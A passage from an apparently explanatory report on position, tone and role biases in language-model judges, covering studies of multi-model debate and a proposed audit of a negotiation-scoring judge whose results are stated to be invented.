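| Longer answer | 74.6% | 68.7% | 70.4% | 76.5% |
| Majority opinion | 74.8% | 72.1% | 71.9% | 73.3% |
| Reasoning first | 88.3% | 75.8% | 71.7% | 87.3% |

Ma and colleagues found that verdicts became less consistent on all four tests after one round of debate, with every pair of models. They conclude that debate amplifies all four biases. But their measure counts every changed verdict, including any that would have changed if the same prompt were run again. A debate has more steps at which answers can vary, so this random variation may explain part of the drop.

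The meta-judge's results were close to the single judge's. Adding more verdicts helped most against position effects. The choice of critic also matters. GPT-4o-mini kept 79.3% of its verdicts in the order test when it judged alone, but 64.8% after three rounds with a copy of itself as the critic. With a critic modified to have no position bias, it kept 83.1%.

*Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also found that debate reduced agreement with people. Six small or medium-sized models scored Korean essays and English summaries from 1 to 5, either alone or in a debate between a strict and a lenient copy of the model. On average, a single judge agreed best with people on both tasks. Its typical error on the essays was 0.64 points, versus 0.94 for the debate.

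The strict judge caused most of the error. People gave the essays an average of 3.49, a single judge gave 3.35, and the strict and lenient pair gave 2.90. Two neutral judges who debated gave 3.25, with a typical error of 0.73. Assigning the strict and lenient roles to different models didn't fix this. A developer might similarly give each party its own judge and have the two negotiate a score, but if one judge argued more severely, the result could favour that judge's party.

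### A proposed audit of one judge

The following audit is a proposal that combines methods described above, and its results are invented. A developer takes 280 finished campsite negotiations and calls the camper who wrote more A and the other B. The judge estimates both campers' payoffs, with their values in the prompt. It scores each transcript twice unchanged, to measure variation between runs, then scores five altered versions:

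1. The prompt lists B before A.
2. The campers exchange names, so that Maria becomes Mark and Mark becomes Maria.
3. A's messages become warmer, with every offer and stated need unchanged.
4. B's messages become warmer in the same way.
5. One unit of water moves from B to A in the final deal.

Changing each camper's tone separately follows Sharma and colleagues, who independently changed the gender of each person in a conflict. The last version checks that the judge responds to the facts, because the payoffs should change by the water's value to each camper. A judge that gave everyone 18 points would pass all the other checks. Priest used similar checks and found that all three decision systems responded at least 49 times as strongly to changed facts as to changed style.

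People should check the rewritten messages. One of Priest's two auditing models found important factual changes in 3.3% of the first set of rewrites, and the other found them in 11.7%. The two models agreed on which rewrites had these changes only slightly more often than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.16).

The developer then subtracts the true payoffs from the judge's estimates and averages the errors separately for each camper:

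| Version | A's average error | B's average error |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, A listed first | +3 | −1 |
| B listed first | 0 | +2 |
| Names exchanged | +3 | −1 |
| A warmer | +5 | −1 |
| B warmer | +3 | +1 |
| One water moved to A | +3 | −1 |

In the first row, the average error across both campers is only +1, even though the judge favors A by 4 points. In Deal 1, this judge would give both campers 22 points and miss that B is ahead. If A's messages were warmer, the judge would put A ahead by 2.

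The judge adds 3 points to the score of whoever comes first in the prompt and 2 points for warmth. Names have no effect, and its errors don't grow when the deal changes, so its scores follow the facts. Averaging the scores from both prompt orders leaves errors of +1.5 for A and +0.5 for B. The remaining 1-point gap may come from how much each camper wrote, which the developer could test by padding B's messages. Averaging doesn't reduce the effect of warmth, so the developer might have the judge extract the terms of the deal and let a program calculate the payoffs.

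The developer should then repeat the audit with these remedies on another 280 negotiations, because a remedy can reverse a bias instead of removing it, as rewriting did with Jev.
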